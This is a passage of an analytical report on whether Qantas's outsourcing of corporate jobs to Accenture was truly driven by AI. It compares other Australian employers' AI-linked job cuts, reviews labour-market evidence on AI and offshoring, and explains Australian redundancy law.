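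Within about three months, two big companies bought similar services from the same contractor, but only one gave the speed of AI as a central reason. A company can evidently justify such a deal by its costs and need for skills. That weakens Hudson's suggestion that AI left Qantas no option but to change, at least as a reason for moving finance and marketing jobs.

The comparison with Coles is weaker evidence that Hudson was insincere. Accenture may have sold both companies the same AI tools, in which case AI could have mattered just as much at Coles and its press office said less about it. Airlines and supermarkets also have different concerns. Coles competes on grocery prices, so its customers might like to hear about "cost leadership".

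Coles didn't cite AI, but Scott Cowen of the ASU still accused it of hiding its motive. He said Coles wanted people to believe that its offshoring was about "seamless, personalised digital experiences", when in his view a company with a profit of well over A$1 billion was finding new ways to spend less on its staff. He made the same charge against Qantas, where the explanation he rejected was AI.

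Other companies have offshored work without emphasising AI. Woolworths confirmed that it would move some of its 10,000 corporate jobs overseas. The stationery chain Officeworks is moving some support-office work to a new centre in Bengaluru and had already made dozens of customer service staff in western Sydney redundant, according to The Australia Today's *Australian retail giant to offshore hundreds of IT jobs to India*. University of Technology Sydney's *Australia risks losing its corporate brain* (2026) cites an ABC report that AI would replace some Officeworks roles while others went to India and the Philippines. If that is right, Officeworks is automating and offshoring at the same time.

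*Australia risks losing its corporate brain to offshoring* (University of Sydney, 2026) noted that the reasons these companies gave included efficiency and access to specialised skills. Similarly, *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) said that businesses shrinking in Australia while growing in India, the Philippines and Vietnam had not explicitly attributed those decisions to AI. Uri Gal is probably right that citing AI can make a cut look better, but many companies with the same incentive gave other reasons.

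### How the Commonwealth Bank's claim fell apart

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to handle phone calls. These were among 90 cuts in total (Campbell, 2025, *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*). Outsiders could check the bank's claim because it was saying that software had already reduced the amount of work, whereas Qantas says only that software will do so in time.

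According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the Commonwealth Bank claimed that its bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The union's members, who answered the phones, said calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to take calls. The union said it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission because the bank would not be open about its call numbers.

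On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the bank's first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". The bank apologised. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reported that the 45 people could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

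The overtime was probably the most damaging evidence. A bank that needs its call-centre staff to work extra hours can't easily argue that it has 45 too many of them. Call numbers alone would have been weaker evidence, because a bot could take 2,000 calls a week and the total could still rise if more customers rang. Cyber Daily therefore went a little too far in reporting that the bank's claims about the bot were false, since the bank admitted only that it still needed the people.

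Even the bank's reported figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If the 45 people each worked a standard 38-hour week, they worked 1,710 hours in total, and each call would have to last about 51 minutes to fill that time. At a more ordinary ten minutes each, 2,000 calls would keep about nine people busy, or perhaps a dozen with breaks and quiet periods. On that figure alone, the bank was cutting several times as many jobs as the bot had replaced, though it may have expected the bot to improve or had other reasons to think it was overstaffed.

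Whether this was AI washing depends on what managers believed. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, called AI "a cover for slashing secure jobs". A month earlier she had accused the bank of "cutting jobs because of AI on top of sneakily offshoring work to India", which implies that AI was a real cause. The bank says it made a mistake. The overtime and the apology don't settle the question, because both could be expected whether managers badly overestimated the bot or used it as an excuse to cut costs.

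Qantas staff will find it much harder to run the same check. When the bank cut too many jobs, the team losing people was still taking the calls and noticed within weeks. If Accenture's software fails to process catering invoices, the extra work will fall on Accenture's staff in India, where the former clerks at Mascot won't see it. Accenture can add people there without telling anyone in Australia. Only Qantas and Accenture will have the figures, so the union would need a way to get them.

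### Atlassian and the fear of AI

Atlassian, a Sydney company that makes software for planning and tracking office work, announced in March 2026 that it would cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. According to UC Today, its co-founder and chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, wrote to staff that it would be "disingenuous" to deny that AI affected the skills the company needed and, in some teams, the number of people. He called the cuts "primarily about adaptation".

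Atlassian's cuts don't look like offshoring. Of the 1,600 jobs cut, about 640 were in North America, 480 in Australia and 250 in India, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026). A company moving work to India would be unlikely to start by cutting hundreds of jobs there. More than 900 of the jobs were in software research and development, where AI tools are very capable.

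Five months earlier, though, Cannon-Brookes had predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years' time, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). He argued that AI would make engineers more efficient without reducing how many the company needed. He could still be right, since a company can cut now and hire later. But cutting hundreds of development jobs so soon after that prediction is odd, and the reason may have been something other than a change of mind about AI's abilities.

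The most obvious possible reason for Atlassian's layoffs is its share price, which had fallen by more than half since January. Investors were selling shares across the software sector because they feared that AI agents would make conventional business software obsolete. Atlassian's sales were still healthy. TechRepublic's *More Tech Layoffs* reported that its cloud revenue was growing by more than 25%. CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales* reported that the company planned to spend part of the savings on AI and on selling to large customers.

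AI can therefore be a real cause of job cuts at a company where it hasn't taken over anyone's work. Investors who are frightened by AI may want higher profits, and investing in AI can be expensive. Both explanations are versions of the claim that competition from AI forces a company to reorganise. Atlassian has far better evidence for that claim than Qantas does, because AI threatens to replace the product Atlassian sells, while nobody expects it to replace flights.

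Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) mentioned a less flattering explanation alongside AI, a "broader post-Covid industry slowdown". Many software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and some would have had too many people by 2026 even without AI. When Atlassian cut customer support jobs earlier, it said customers needed less help and that "these roles are not being replaced by AI", according to Cyber Daily (2026).

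### The evidence from WiseTech

Of these five employers, WiseTech has published the best evidence that AI changed the work. It makes CargoWise, software that freight companies use to manage shipments and customs. In February 2026 it said it would cut about 2,000 jobs by mid-2027, starting with up to half of its staff in product development and customer service. Its chief executive, Zubin Appoo, said "the era of manually writing code as the core act of engineering is over" in WiseTech Global's *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026).

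By August about 1,200 of those jobs had gone. In its annual results presentation, WiseTech Global (2026) said that AI wrote or helped to write more than 90% of its code, that engineering productivity had risen 45% and that customer service was completing support tickets 22% faster. The first figure is the least informative, because "helped to write" could cover an engineer who accepts a single suggested line. Qantas has not offered measurements like the other two.

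A 45% rise in productivity would justify a large cut, but a smaller one than WiseTech planned. If each engineer produces 45% more, 69 can do the work of 100, so the company needs 31% fewer for the same output. Halving the team would require each remaining engineer to produce twice as much. In customer service, a 22% improvement would reduce the staff needed by roughly a fifth.

The cuts so far are close to those percentages. If 2,000 jobs were half of the two departments, the departments had about 4,000 people, and the 1,200 jobs cut so far are 30% of that. The other 800 cuts would require AI to improve further, which may well happen by mid-2027. The comparison is rough because the job cuts include e2open, an American software company that WiseTech bought in 2025, and the productivity figures don't.

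WiseTech doesn't explain in the presentation how it measured productivity. In February it said it had delivered 1,060 product enhancements in the six months to December 2025. In August it gave a full-year total of 1,827, which leaves 767 for the second half, a fall of 28%. One wouldn't expect that fall if engineers had become much more productive, but it doesn't prove that the AI tools disappointed, because enhancements vary in size and many staff spent those months waiting to hear whether they would lose their jobs.

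WiseTech also had ordinary financial reasons to save money. It borrowed heavily to buy e2open, and its net finance costs rose from US$3.5 million to US$133.6 million in a year. The AI programme is saving it US$34 million a year, about a quarter of those costs. Combining the two companies is saving more, US$64 million, and an earlier efficiency programme is saving US$17 million.

The AI saving is only about US$28,000 for each of the 1,200 jobs, which is very little for a software company. This is probably partly because WiseTech treats about half of its development spending as an investment, so cutting a developer's salary doesn't fully show up in the profit measure it used. Some of the jobs may also have been in countries with low wages. Either way, the saving is too small to suggest that the AI programme was aimed only at investors.

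WiseTech told staff in most countries that AI was the reason for the cuts, but not staff in China. Workers elsewhere received an email headed "Our AI Transformation – next steps", while the Chinese version was headed "Our global transformation – next steps" and didn't mention AI. Chinese law makes AI a risky reason for dismissing people, according to Information Age's *WiseTech's damaging AI layoffs hit by scandal*. People Matters' *WiseTech AI job cuts spark China email row and staff revolt* reported that a Chinese court had recently awarded the equivalent of almost A$53,000 to a worker whose employer had replaced them with AI. Appoo confirmed that the emails differed and cited "different legal and regulatory requirements".

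In China, WiseTech thus did the reverse of AI washing by leaving out a reason it was giving everyone else, because of the possible consequences of stating it there. Qantas also chose its words with an audience in mind, as every company does. The wording of an announcement is therefore weak evidence of motive, whether or not it mentions AI.

WiseTech made a similarly convenient claim in Australia, where the first round of redundancies involved almost 200 people. A spokesperson told Information Age that the restructure was "not a cost cutting exercise", but in February Appoo had listed "a structurally lower cost base" among the results he expected from it. AI can both transform a company and cut its costs, and WiseTech would have been more believable if it had said so.

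WiseTech's business has held up since the cuts. At the annual meeting on 27 November, executives said earnings might exceed the company's forecast, and the shares jumped 16%, according to The Queenslander's *Tech billionaire upbeat as firm moves past turbulence* (2026). CargoWise revenue was still growing at 11%, the same rate as in the year to June. This mildly supports WiseTech's claim that it needed fewer people. But freight companies can't easily change the software that runs their business, so even a serious decline in quality might take years to affect revenue.

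### What these cases suggest about Qantas

Qantas has more in common with Telstra's venture and Coles than with WiseTech, because most of the work at Qantas and Coles is going to people in India. WiseTech says software now does much of the work of its former engineers. Telstra's venture is therefore a better guide to what Qantas's Mascot headquarters will look like in 2028, even though Qantas's statements about AI transforming its business sound more like WiseTech's.

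Telstra's example is only moderately useful. Its venture employed data and AI specialists, whose work is very different from paying invoices, and it was less than a year old when it proposed the cuts. Accenture may also have learned from the venture. The case makes it more plausible that Qantas work will be done in India for several years before much of it is automated, but a single venture can't show how long that stage usually lasts.

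WiseTech is a better guide to the evidence Qantas could publish. Six months after announcing its cuts, it published figures on AI's effect, and outsiders could compare them with its other figures and find problems. Once Accenture has run the finance work for a year, Qantas could publish the number of invoices, the share that software paid without human help, and the number of people in both countries who handled the rest.

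These five employers don't give a reliable rate of AI washing. If a reader judged the Commonwealth Bank to be the only clear case among them, the share would be 20%, but even if the five had been picked at random, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 72%.

The employers in this section are well known because they are large, because a union fought them or because the story was embarrassing, so they are not a random sample. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that blame AI for job cuts, ten might be misleading people. If reporters covered eight of those ten but only 12 of the 90 honest ones, newspaper readers would see 20 cases and conclude that 40% of companies were misleading people, four times the true share.

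The bias can also run the other way. A company that blames AI for job cuts caused by offshoring, and isn't found out, never becomes a famous example. Neither does a company that uses software instead of hiring replacements when people leave, because it has no redundancies to announce.

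## How many jobs is AI costing, and how common is AI washing?

As far as economists can tell, AI had eliminated few jobs in Australia by early 2026. There is no reliable estimate of how common AI washing is. The methods for measuring AI's effect on employment also can't easily separate it from the effect of offshoring, which the unions suspect at Qantas.

### The Australian evidence

On 9 November 2026, the day before the Qantas announcement, Sarah Hunter, an assistant governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), gave a speech on AI and the economy. MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026) quoted the main passage on jobs. Hunter saw little evidence of large effects on total employment in advanced economies. Most of the Australian firms the bank talks to said that AI had not yet changed their headcount and that they didn't expect it to over the next year.

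Hunter did see "tentative signs of adjustment". Job ads and employment were weaker in occupations where AI could do more of the tasks, and growth was stronger elsewhere, particularly for young workers. But the differences were modest, and Hunter thought it was too early to say whether AI explained them.

An RBA economist published a note on the same subject that day, *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major 2026), which doesn't represent the bank's official view. Major grouped occupations by their exposure to AI and compared them before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Major mainly cautions that exposure measures what AI could do, not whether anyone uses it. A highly exposed accounts team, for example, may not use AI at all. Exposed jobs also tend to be ones where AI can help people work better, so high exposure could lead to more hiring or less.

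The most detailed Australian study is the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), published in July. It found no broad upheaval. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. If the most exposed group had grown as fast as the least exposed, it would have had about 3.7% more jobs.

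That gap may not be due to AI, because clerical work had been shrinking as a share of employment for many years. The department built a statistical model to test whether the link between exposure and job growth changed after ChatGPT's release. The model used quarterly figures for 355 occupations, starting in February 2015, and exposure scores from a government agency, Jobs and Skills Australia. In an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average, employment was about 2% lower by February 2026 than the earlier trend implied. In an occupation with 100,000 workers, that is about 2,000 jobs in a little over three years, and employers could have cut many of them by not replacing people who left.

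The department then varied the model to see whether the result held. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Version of the model | Estimated effect of exposure | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect starts a year after ChatGPT | More negative than the main result | 0.0046 |
| Hours worked instead of jobs | About the same | 0.068 |
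| Pandemic period left out | Smaller | 0.14 |
| An older American set of exposure scores | Smaller | 0.25 |
| Scores based on how people use Anthropic's Claude | Close to zero | 0.95 |
| Job ads instead of jobs | Positive | 0.092 |

The first row is what one would expect if companies took time to adopt AI. The two rows with other exposure scores are more worrying, because the result shouldn't depend so much on whose list of exposed occupations the department uses. The department called its finding a reason to keep monitoring, not clear evidence that AI had reduced employment, which seems right.

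The RBA and the department agree, but Major's note uses the same Jobs and Skills Australia scores as the department's main model, so an error in the scores would affect both. They don't fully agree on job ads. Hunter counted weaker advertising in exposed occupations among the signs of adjustment, but the department found that ads for those occupations were already growing more slowly before ChatGPT, and that the gap, if anything, narrowed afterwards.

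Neither approach can measure total job losses from AI, because both compare some occupations with others. If AI reduced hiring equally in every occupation, the comparison would show no effect. If a clerk lost a job to software and became a carer, the gap between the two occupations would widen by two jobs, even though total employment had not changed.

Many of the jobs Qantas is moving are highly exposed to AI. Accounting clerks, purchasing clerks and marketing professionals are among the largest occupations in the most exposed fifth, while human resource managers are in the middle. But an exposed occupation can still grow. The number of software programmers, who are also in the most exposed fifth, rose by 25% between November 2022 and February 2026.

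### Interest rates and weak hiring

The department's data stop in February 2026, when unemployment was 4.2%, and the jobs market has weakened since. The rate was 4.7% in September, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Unemployment rate at 4.7% in September* (2026), and that was the latest figure when Qantas announced its deal. It rose to 4.9% in October, the highest for five years, according to the bureau's *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%* (2026). The RBA had forecast only 4.7% for December, according to Xinhua's *Australian unemployment rate rises to 5-year high* (2026).

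Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 reached 11.3% in October, compared with an average of 9.2% since May 2022. In July the department said that young people had mostly held up well. That conclusion needs checking against newer data, particularly because overseas researchers who find an effect of AI usually find it among the young.

Interest rates are a more obvious cause of the recent weakness. Jose and Chen reported that the RBA had raised them five times in 2026 by the time of the Qantas announcement, to their highest level in 18 years. When borrowing costs more, households spend less and companies put off hiring. People looking for a first job usually suffer early, because companies find it easier not to hire than to dismiss staff. Youth unemployment would therefore probably have risen in 2026 even without AI.

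Earlier interest rate rises also make the older data hard to interpret. In February 2026 only 4.2% of workers had started with their employer in the previous three months, down from 5.5% in November 2022 and an average of 5.1% before the pandemic. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said the fall coincided with higher interest rates and seemed to come from fewer people switching jobs. Workers who stay in jobs they would otherwise have left have not lost anything to AI, at least not directly.

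Australian employers had 325,000 open positions in August 2026, 31.2% below the peak of May 2022, according to Xinhua's *Two-thirds of Australian businesses expect no AI impact on job vacancies* (2026). AI can't have started that fall, which began before ChatGPT was released, but it could have deepened it later.

Ads on SEEK, Australia's main job site, fell by 6.4% in the year to October, while ads mentioning AI skills rose by 72.6%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. The rise slightly supports Vanessa Hudson's complaint that Qantas can't hire people with AI skills fast enough, since it has more competition for them. The figures don't show whether AI can do the work of the people in accounts payable.

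### Young workers and hiring overseas

Most overseas studies also find little effect on total employment. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found no "discernible disruption" in the broader American labour market since ChatGPT's release, according to the department's review of the research. Researchers disagree mainly about young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track millions of workers by age and occupation, and controlled for how well each employer was doing. In the original version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations had not fallen, and had often grown.

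That pattern makes some sense because AI is good at what people learn from books and worse at what they pick up over years in a job, so it competes more directly with graduates than with their bosses. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) also found small negative effects in the United States, but only among young workers exposed to AI, and Klein Teeselink (2025) found something similar in Britain.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed workers about their chatbot use and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. In the 2025 version of their study, they ruled out an average effect larger than 1% on either. This is strong evidence about Danish workers in roughly the first two years after ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about 2026, because AI has improved so much since.

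Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that working from home could instead account for the American decline among young workers in exposed jobs. People can often do these jobs remotely, which may favour established staff over newcomers, perhaps because it is hard to train a beginner over video calls. This matters for Qantas because work that can be done from home in Sydney can often be done from an office in Bengaluru, so a study that can't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work will probably have trouble separating them from those of offshoring too.

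Few Australian studies so far have examined individual workers. The department cites Gross (2026), who used linked government records and found that earnings and hiring were no worse overall in exposed occupations than elsewhere, though there were some signs of lower hiring among younger workers in exposed occupations. Researchers at CSIRO, the national science agency, found no negative effects.

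Where overseas researchers find an effect on young people, it seems to come from weaker hiring. Major noted signs of lower employment and job-finding rates for young people in exposed occupations, rather than more layoffs. Suppose a company that used to hire 50 finance graduates a year hires only 20 because AI does the rest of the work. Graduates then have 30 fewer jobs open to them, even though the company hasn't dismissed anyone.

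Layoff announcements alone would miss those 30 jobs. But the company could have left the same gap by hiring 30 people in India, and domestic hiring figures wouldn't show whether it had done that or used AI.

### How researchers try to measure AI washing

The simplest method is to count the job cuts companies attribute to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps the best-known count. Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that companies had cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts in 2026 by the end of November. That was 21% of the cuts Challenger counted, and 2.6 times the 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms.

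The count is useful for tracking what companies say, but it can't measure AI washing because Challenger records honest and dishonest attributions in the same way. The total would rise whether AI replaced more people in 2026 or companies found it a more attractive explanation. Someone also has to choose a heading for each mixed case. In an Australian version, that would mean settling the disputed question of whether the 850 Qantas jobs belonged under AI, outsourcing or cost-cutting.

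Surveys avoid some of these problems, since employers have less reason to impress statisticians than investors. In August 2026 the Australian Bureau of Statistics added questions about AI to its job vacancies survey. In the results, published as *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026), about 82% of businesses said AI had not affected their vacancies, 4% said it had reduced them and less than 1% said it had increased them. The share reporting a reduction was highest in media and telecommunications, at 16%. For the next 12 months, 8% of businesses expected AI to reduce vacancies and 1% expected it to increase them.

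These answers suggest that AI is a minor factor for most employers. But they are percentages of businesses, not jobs, so a firm with ten staff can count as much as one with 28,000. The survey leaves out businesses with fewer than five employees. It also covers only vacancies, so a company could truthfully report no effect and then make half its finance department redundant.

In late 2025, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Technology Investment and AI* reported that the companies it surveyed expected AI to save labour over the long term, though they were very unsure how much or when. Together with Hunter's remark that most firms expect no change in headcount over the next year, this suggests that many Australian managers expect job losses eventually but not soon. Qantas's plan to automate "in time" fits that pattern, but announcing the cuts now is less common.

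The most convincing test would compare the reason a company gave with what it did next. Researchers could take 100 companies that blamed AI for job cuts and 100 similar companies that cut jobs without mentioning AI, then follow both groups for two years. If the companies that blamed AI refilled the same jobs more often, at home or abroad, many of their explanations were probably wrong.

Even this test would catch honest mistakes as well as lies, and the Commonwealth Bank's reversed cuts could have been either. The test would also work badly for outsourcing, because the new jobs appear at the contractor. Accenture recruits in India for many clients, so a researcher who found its advertisement for an invoice clerk wouldn't know whether the clerk would work for Qantas.

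### New York's checkbox

Since March 2025, New York State has required employers planning a large layoff to say whether the job losses are related to "technological innovation or automation". The question is on the state's WARN notice, named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. American employers have to file a WARN notice before a large layoff, and in New York they must usually do so 90 days in advance. An employer that ticks the box must then pick the technology, such as AI or robots, as Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explained in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*.

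In the first year, no business reported AI as a reason for its layoffs. The National Law Review said that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it was and businesses weren't reporting it.

The first is possible but hard to reconcile with what companies were telling the public. New York has roughly 6% of American jobs, so a proportionate share of the 54,694 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI by November 2025 would be about 3,300. Some of these would have been in layoffs too small to require a notice, and technology companies employ more people on the west coast, but zero is still surprisingly low.

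So some companies probably gave the public one reason and the state another, or at least interpreted the form very narrowly. A company that cuts staff to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do their work next year, could argue that automation has not yet caused any job losses. Lawyers tend to prefer this narrow reading because ticking the box creates a record that a union or journalist can use later.

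Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the human-resources company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Uri Gal argues almost the opposite, that AI makes cuts look innovative. Both can be right, because investors may like to hear that software has replaced people, while the workers being replaced generally don't. WiseTech had reasons both to mention AI and to omit it, and it cited AI to most of its staff but left it out of the email to China.

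Companies can therefore blame AI falsely and also hide its role, and the two can cancel out in the totals. Suppose companies cut 1,000 jobs, and AI is the main cause of 200. They admit this for 100 of the 200, and wrongly blame AI for 100 of the other 800. A count based on stated reasons would be 200, the correct total, even though half of the attributions were false and companies concealed half of the real cases. With different numbers, the count could be far too high or too low, and it would be impossible to tell which from the count alone.

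On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that will require extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law leaves existing penalties unchanged. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, supporters were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

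Annual reports would probably be more useful than a checkbox, because they could record hiring that never happened. But an employer would still be judging its own motives. A better form would ask for verifiable facts, such as which software does the work now, when it started, and how many people at contractors do the same tasks.

### Why national figures can't settle the Qantas case

The Qantas cuts are too small and too late to affect any of these statistics. Employment in Australia fell by about 44,000 in October 2026, more than 50 times the number of jobs in the Accenture deal, and the first changes at Qantas aren't due until mid-2027.

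When offshored jobs show up in the statistics, they could easily look like jobs lost to AI. Suppose Qantas moves 200 accounting clerks' jobs to India, where the work involves no AI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' model would count that fall in Australian employment as evidence that AI exposure reduces employment, because accounting clerks are among the most exposed occupations and the fall came after November 2022. The department warned about this kind of error, listing global trade among the other things that could affect exposed occupations. If many Australian companies are offshoring office work, part of the 2% effect could be due to offshoring.

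A good estimate of how common AI washing is would help only a little more. If researchers showed that 40% of companies that blame AI are misleading people, 40% would be a sensible first guess at the chance that Qantas is too. Learning that most of the work was going to India, or that Accenture was investing in the airline's data platforms, should change that guess, and facts like these would soon matter more than the average.

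Qantas's claim is about what AI will do to corporate services over the next several years, and employment data up to 2026 can't refute it. The national evidence is most useful against a claim Qantas hasn't made, that AI has already made hundreds of office workers at an ordinary company unnecessary. The evidence does make Hudson's urgency look unusual, since most of the firms that talk to the RBA are using, planning to use or considering AI, and don't expect it to change their headcount in the next year.

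## What does Australian law require of Qantas, and does its reason for the cuts matter?

Australian employment law gives companies a lot of freedom to cut jobs, and Qantas doesn't have to prove that AI was the reason. Under the Fair Work Act 2009, the main federal workplace law, Qantas can outsource work because software has improved, wages are lower in India or it wants a simpler head office. But it has to consult staff, look for other jobs for them and pay the people who leave. A few reasons are unlawful, and failing to disprove one of them has already cost Qantas A$210 million.

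### What Qantas has to do before anyone leaves

Some of Qantas's duties depend on its workplace agreement with the ASU. Around 3,600 union members accepted a new agreement in December 2025, and it includes job security protections, according to *‘Significant’ pay rise secured for frontline Qantas staff* (Doraisamy, 2025). The previous agreement, *Australian Services Union (Qantas Airways Limited) Agreement 12* (Fair Work Commission, 2023), had a part on compulsory redundancy, including clauses on consultation, redeployment, review rights and re-employment. Unions rarely give up terms like these, so the new agreement probably has similar ones.

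The 2023 agreement covered the nine ordinary grades of airline officer throughout the company. It covered the two senior professional grades above them only in areas that keep flights running, such as freight, airports and safety, and in a few others, such as learning and development. Those areas did not include finance, procurement or marketing. An invoice clerk at the Mascot head office would therefore have had the agreement's protection, while a senior procurement specialist might not. If the new agreement has the same limits, some of the 850 have weaker rights than others.

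An employer usually has to consult only after it has made its decision. Under a standard industry award clause published by the Fair Work Commission (2024), the duty begins with a "definite decision" to make major changes. The employer must then, "as soon as practicable", tell the affected employees and their representatives, and discuss the likely effects and ways to reduce the harm. The Act has a similar rule for an employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological or structural reasons. The employer must tell the unions that have members among those people and give the unions a chance to discuss how to avoid or reduce the dismissals.

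The New Daily reported that Qantas had already signed the Accenture deal when it emailed staff. Under the usual wording, that is lawful unless the new ASU agreement requires earlier talks. So the union's complaint that Qantas announces cuts first and consults later is a better argument for changing the law than for claiming Qantas broke it.

If the board made its decision weeks before 10 November, the ASU could still argue that talks didn't start as soon as practicable. The union would need board papers to support that argument, and it doesn't have them.

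In the talks, Qantas can still agree to change the dates or let volunteers leave first, but even small concessions could now be expensive. If it has guaranteed Accenture a certain amount of work, it might have to pay a penalty for keeping an extra 50 jobs in Sydney.

Before it dismisses 15 or more people, Qantas must also notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the welfare system. The notice has to give the reasons for the dismissals, the number and types of employees affected, and the timing. Like New York's layoff form, it records only the employer's account. The agency doesn't publish these notices, so the public can't use them to check whether Qantas cites "AI" or "outsourcing".

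The legal minimum for redundancy pay depends on length of service. It rises from four weeks' pay after one year to 16 weeks after nine, then falls to 12 weeks after ten, because long-serving employees also get extra leave. An invoice clerk who has worked at Qantas for 15 years and earns A$90,000 would get at least 12 weeks' pay, about A$20,800, plus a notice period of up to five weeks. The 2023 agreement had its own redundancy payments, and payments under such agreements are usually well above the legal minimum. If Qantas finds the clerk an acceptable job elsewhere, it can ask the Fair Work Commission to reduce the legal minimum, even to zero.

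The penalties for poor consultation are fairly weak unless individual employees challenge their dismissals. When an employer fails to consult unions about a large redundancy, the Commission can order it to consult them, but can't use that power to give people their jobs back. The greater risk for Qantas is that employees can claim unfair dismissal if it consults poorly.

### When a redundancy is genuine

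Employees can usually bring an unfair dismissal claim if an award or agreement covers them or if they earn less than a threshold, which was A$183,100 in the year to June 2026. The employer has a complete defence if the dismissal was a "genuine redundancy". Under section 389 of the Act, a redundancy is genuine if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the person's job because of changes in the operational requirements of its business, and if it has met any duty to consult under an award or agreement. The defence fails if it would have been reasonable to redeploy the person within the business or an associated company.

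The Commission has accepted that a job can be redundant when a contractor takes over the work, so the Qantas cuts could meet this test even though somebody in India will still be paying the invoices. HCAMag's *Outsourcing to overseas provider* describes a very similar case. An Australian travel company planned to outsource finance, data and technology support to WNS, a contractor in India, under Project Atlas. A software developer who lost her job argued that the work still existed. The company said that some of her tasks had gone to India, some had gone to colleagues, and some had stopped. The Commission found that the redundancy was genuine.

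The case suggests that Qantas is in a fairly safe legal position, particularly on consultation, though only part of the developer's work went to India, while Qantas may send whole jobs there. The travel company announced its project in November 2023 and began it in January 2024, but didn't hold its group meeting with staff until September 2024. That November it told the developer individually that her job was at risk and asked for feedback by the next day. She called the process superficial and predetermined, but the Commission was satisfied with it. Qantas has allowed about seven months before its first changes, so it should be able to consult more thoroughly than the travel company did.

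An employer that skips required consultation loses the defence. In the Fair Work Commission's *Leesa Zaicos v Tamworth Dementia Respite Service Inc* (2025), an administrator had taken over a struggling care service and dismissed its operations manager by letter, with immediate effect. A member of the Commission thought consultation would have made no difference, because the service needed to save her wages. Three senior members overturned the member's decision. They held that whether consultation would have changed the result is irrelevant to whether a redundancy is genuine, though it might matter later in deciding whether the dismissal was unfair. Qantas therefore can't justify skipping consultation by pointing out that the contract is already signed.

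The reason for the restructure matters much less. In the High Court of Australia's *Helensburgh Coal Pty Ltd v Bartley* (2025), three of the five judges wrote that the employer decides what changes its business needs, and that its decision to do without a job need not be reasonable. Another judge, Simon Steward, said nobody can second-guess that choice, "assuming it to be genuine". When the government introduced the law in 2008, its explanatory notes gave three examples of operational change. Two of them were that a machine could now do the employee's job and that the employer was restructuring to improve efficiency, and Qantas could rely on either.

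AI washing would therefore not normally make a redundancy unlawful. If Qantas moves the clerk's work to India to save on wages but blames AI, it still no longer needs the clerk. The false explanation could make Qantas's witnesses less believable in a hearing, but it wouldn't decide the case.

An employer's explanation matters more when AI is its only ground for saying that it no longer needs the jobs. The Commonwealth Bank had to admit that its 45 call-centre roles were not redundant, because it still needed its own staff to answer the phones. Qantas faces less of that risk, because even if the software never works, Accenture's employees will be doing the job and Qantas still won't need its own.

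### Could Qantas have to give staff a contractor's work?

*Helensburgh Coal* is mainly about redeployment. When demand for coking coal fell during the pandemic, the operator of a mine south of Sydney cut 90 employees, 47 of them through forced redundancies. It also cut its contractors by about 40%, leaving around 60. Twenty-two of the dismissed miners said the company should have given them work that the remaining contractors were doing.

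The company replied that it had no vacancies and the Commission had no right to redesign its business. All five High Court judges rejected this argument. Three of them, in a joint judgment, said "redeployed" doesn't require a vacant position. The Commission can consider whether an employer could reasonably have changed how it used its workforce, including by replacing contractors with its own employees, but the Commission can't change the nature of the business.

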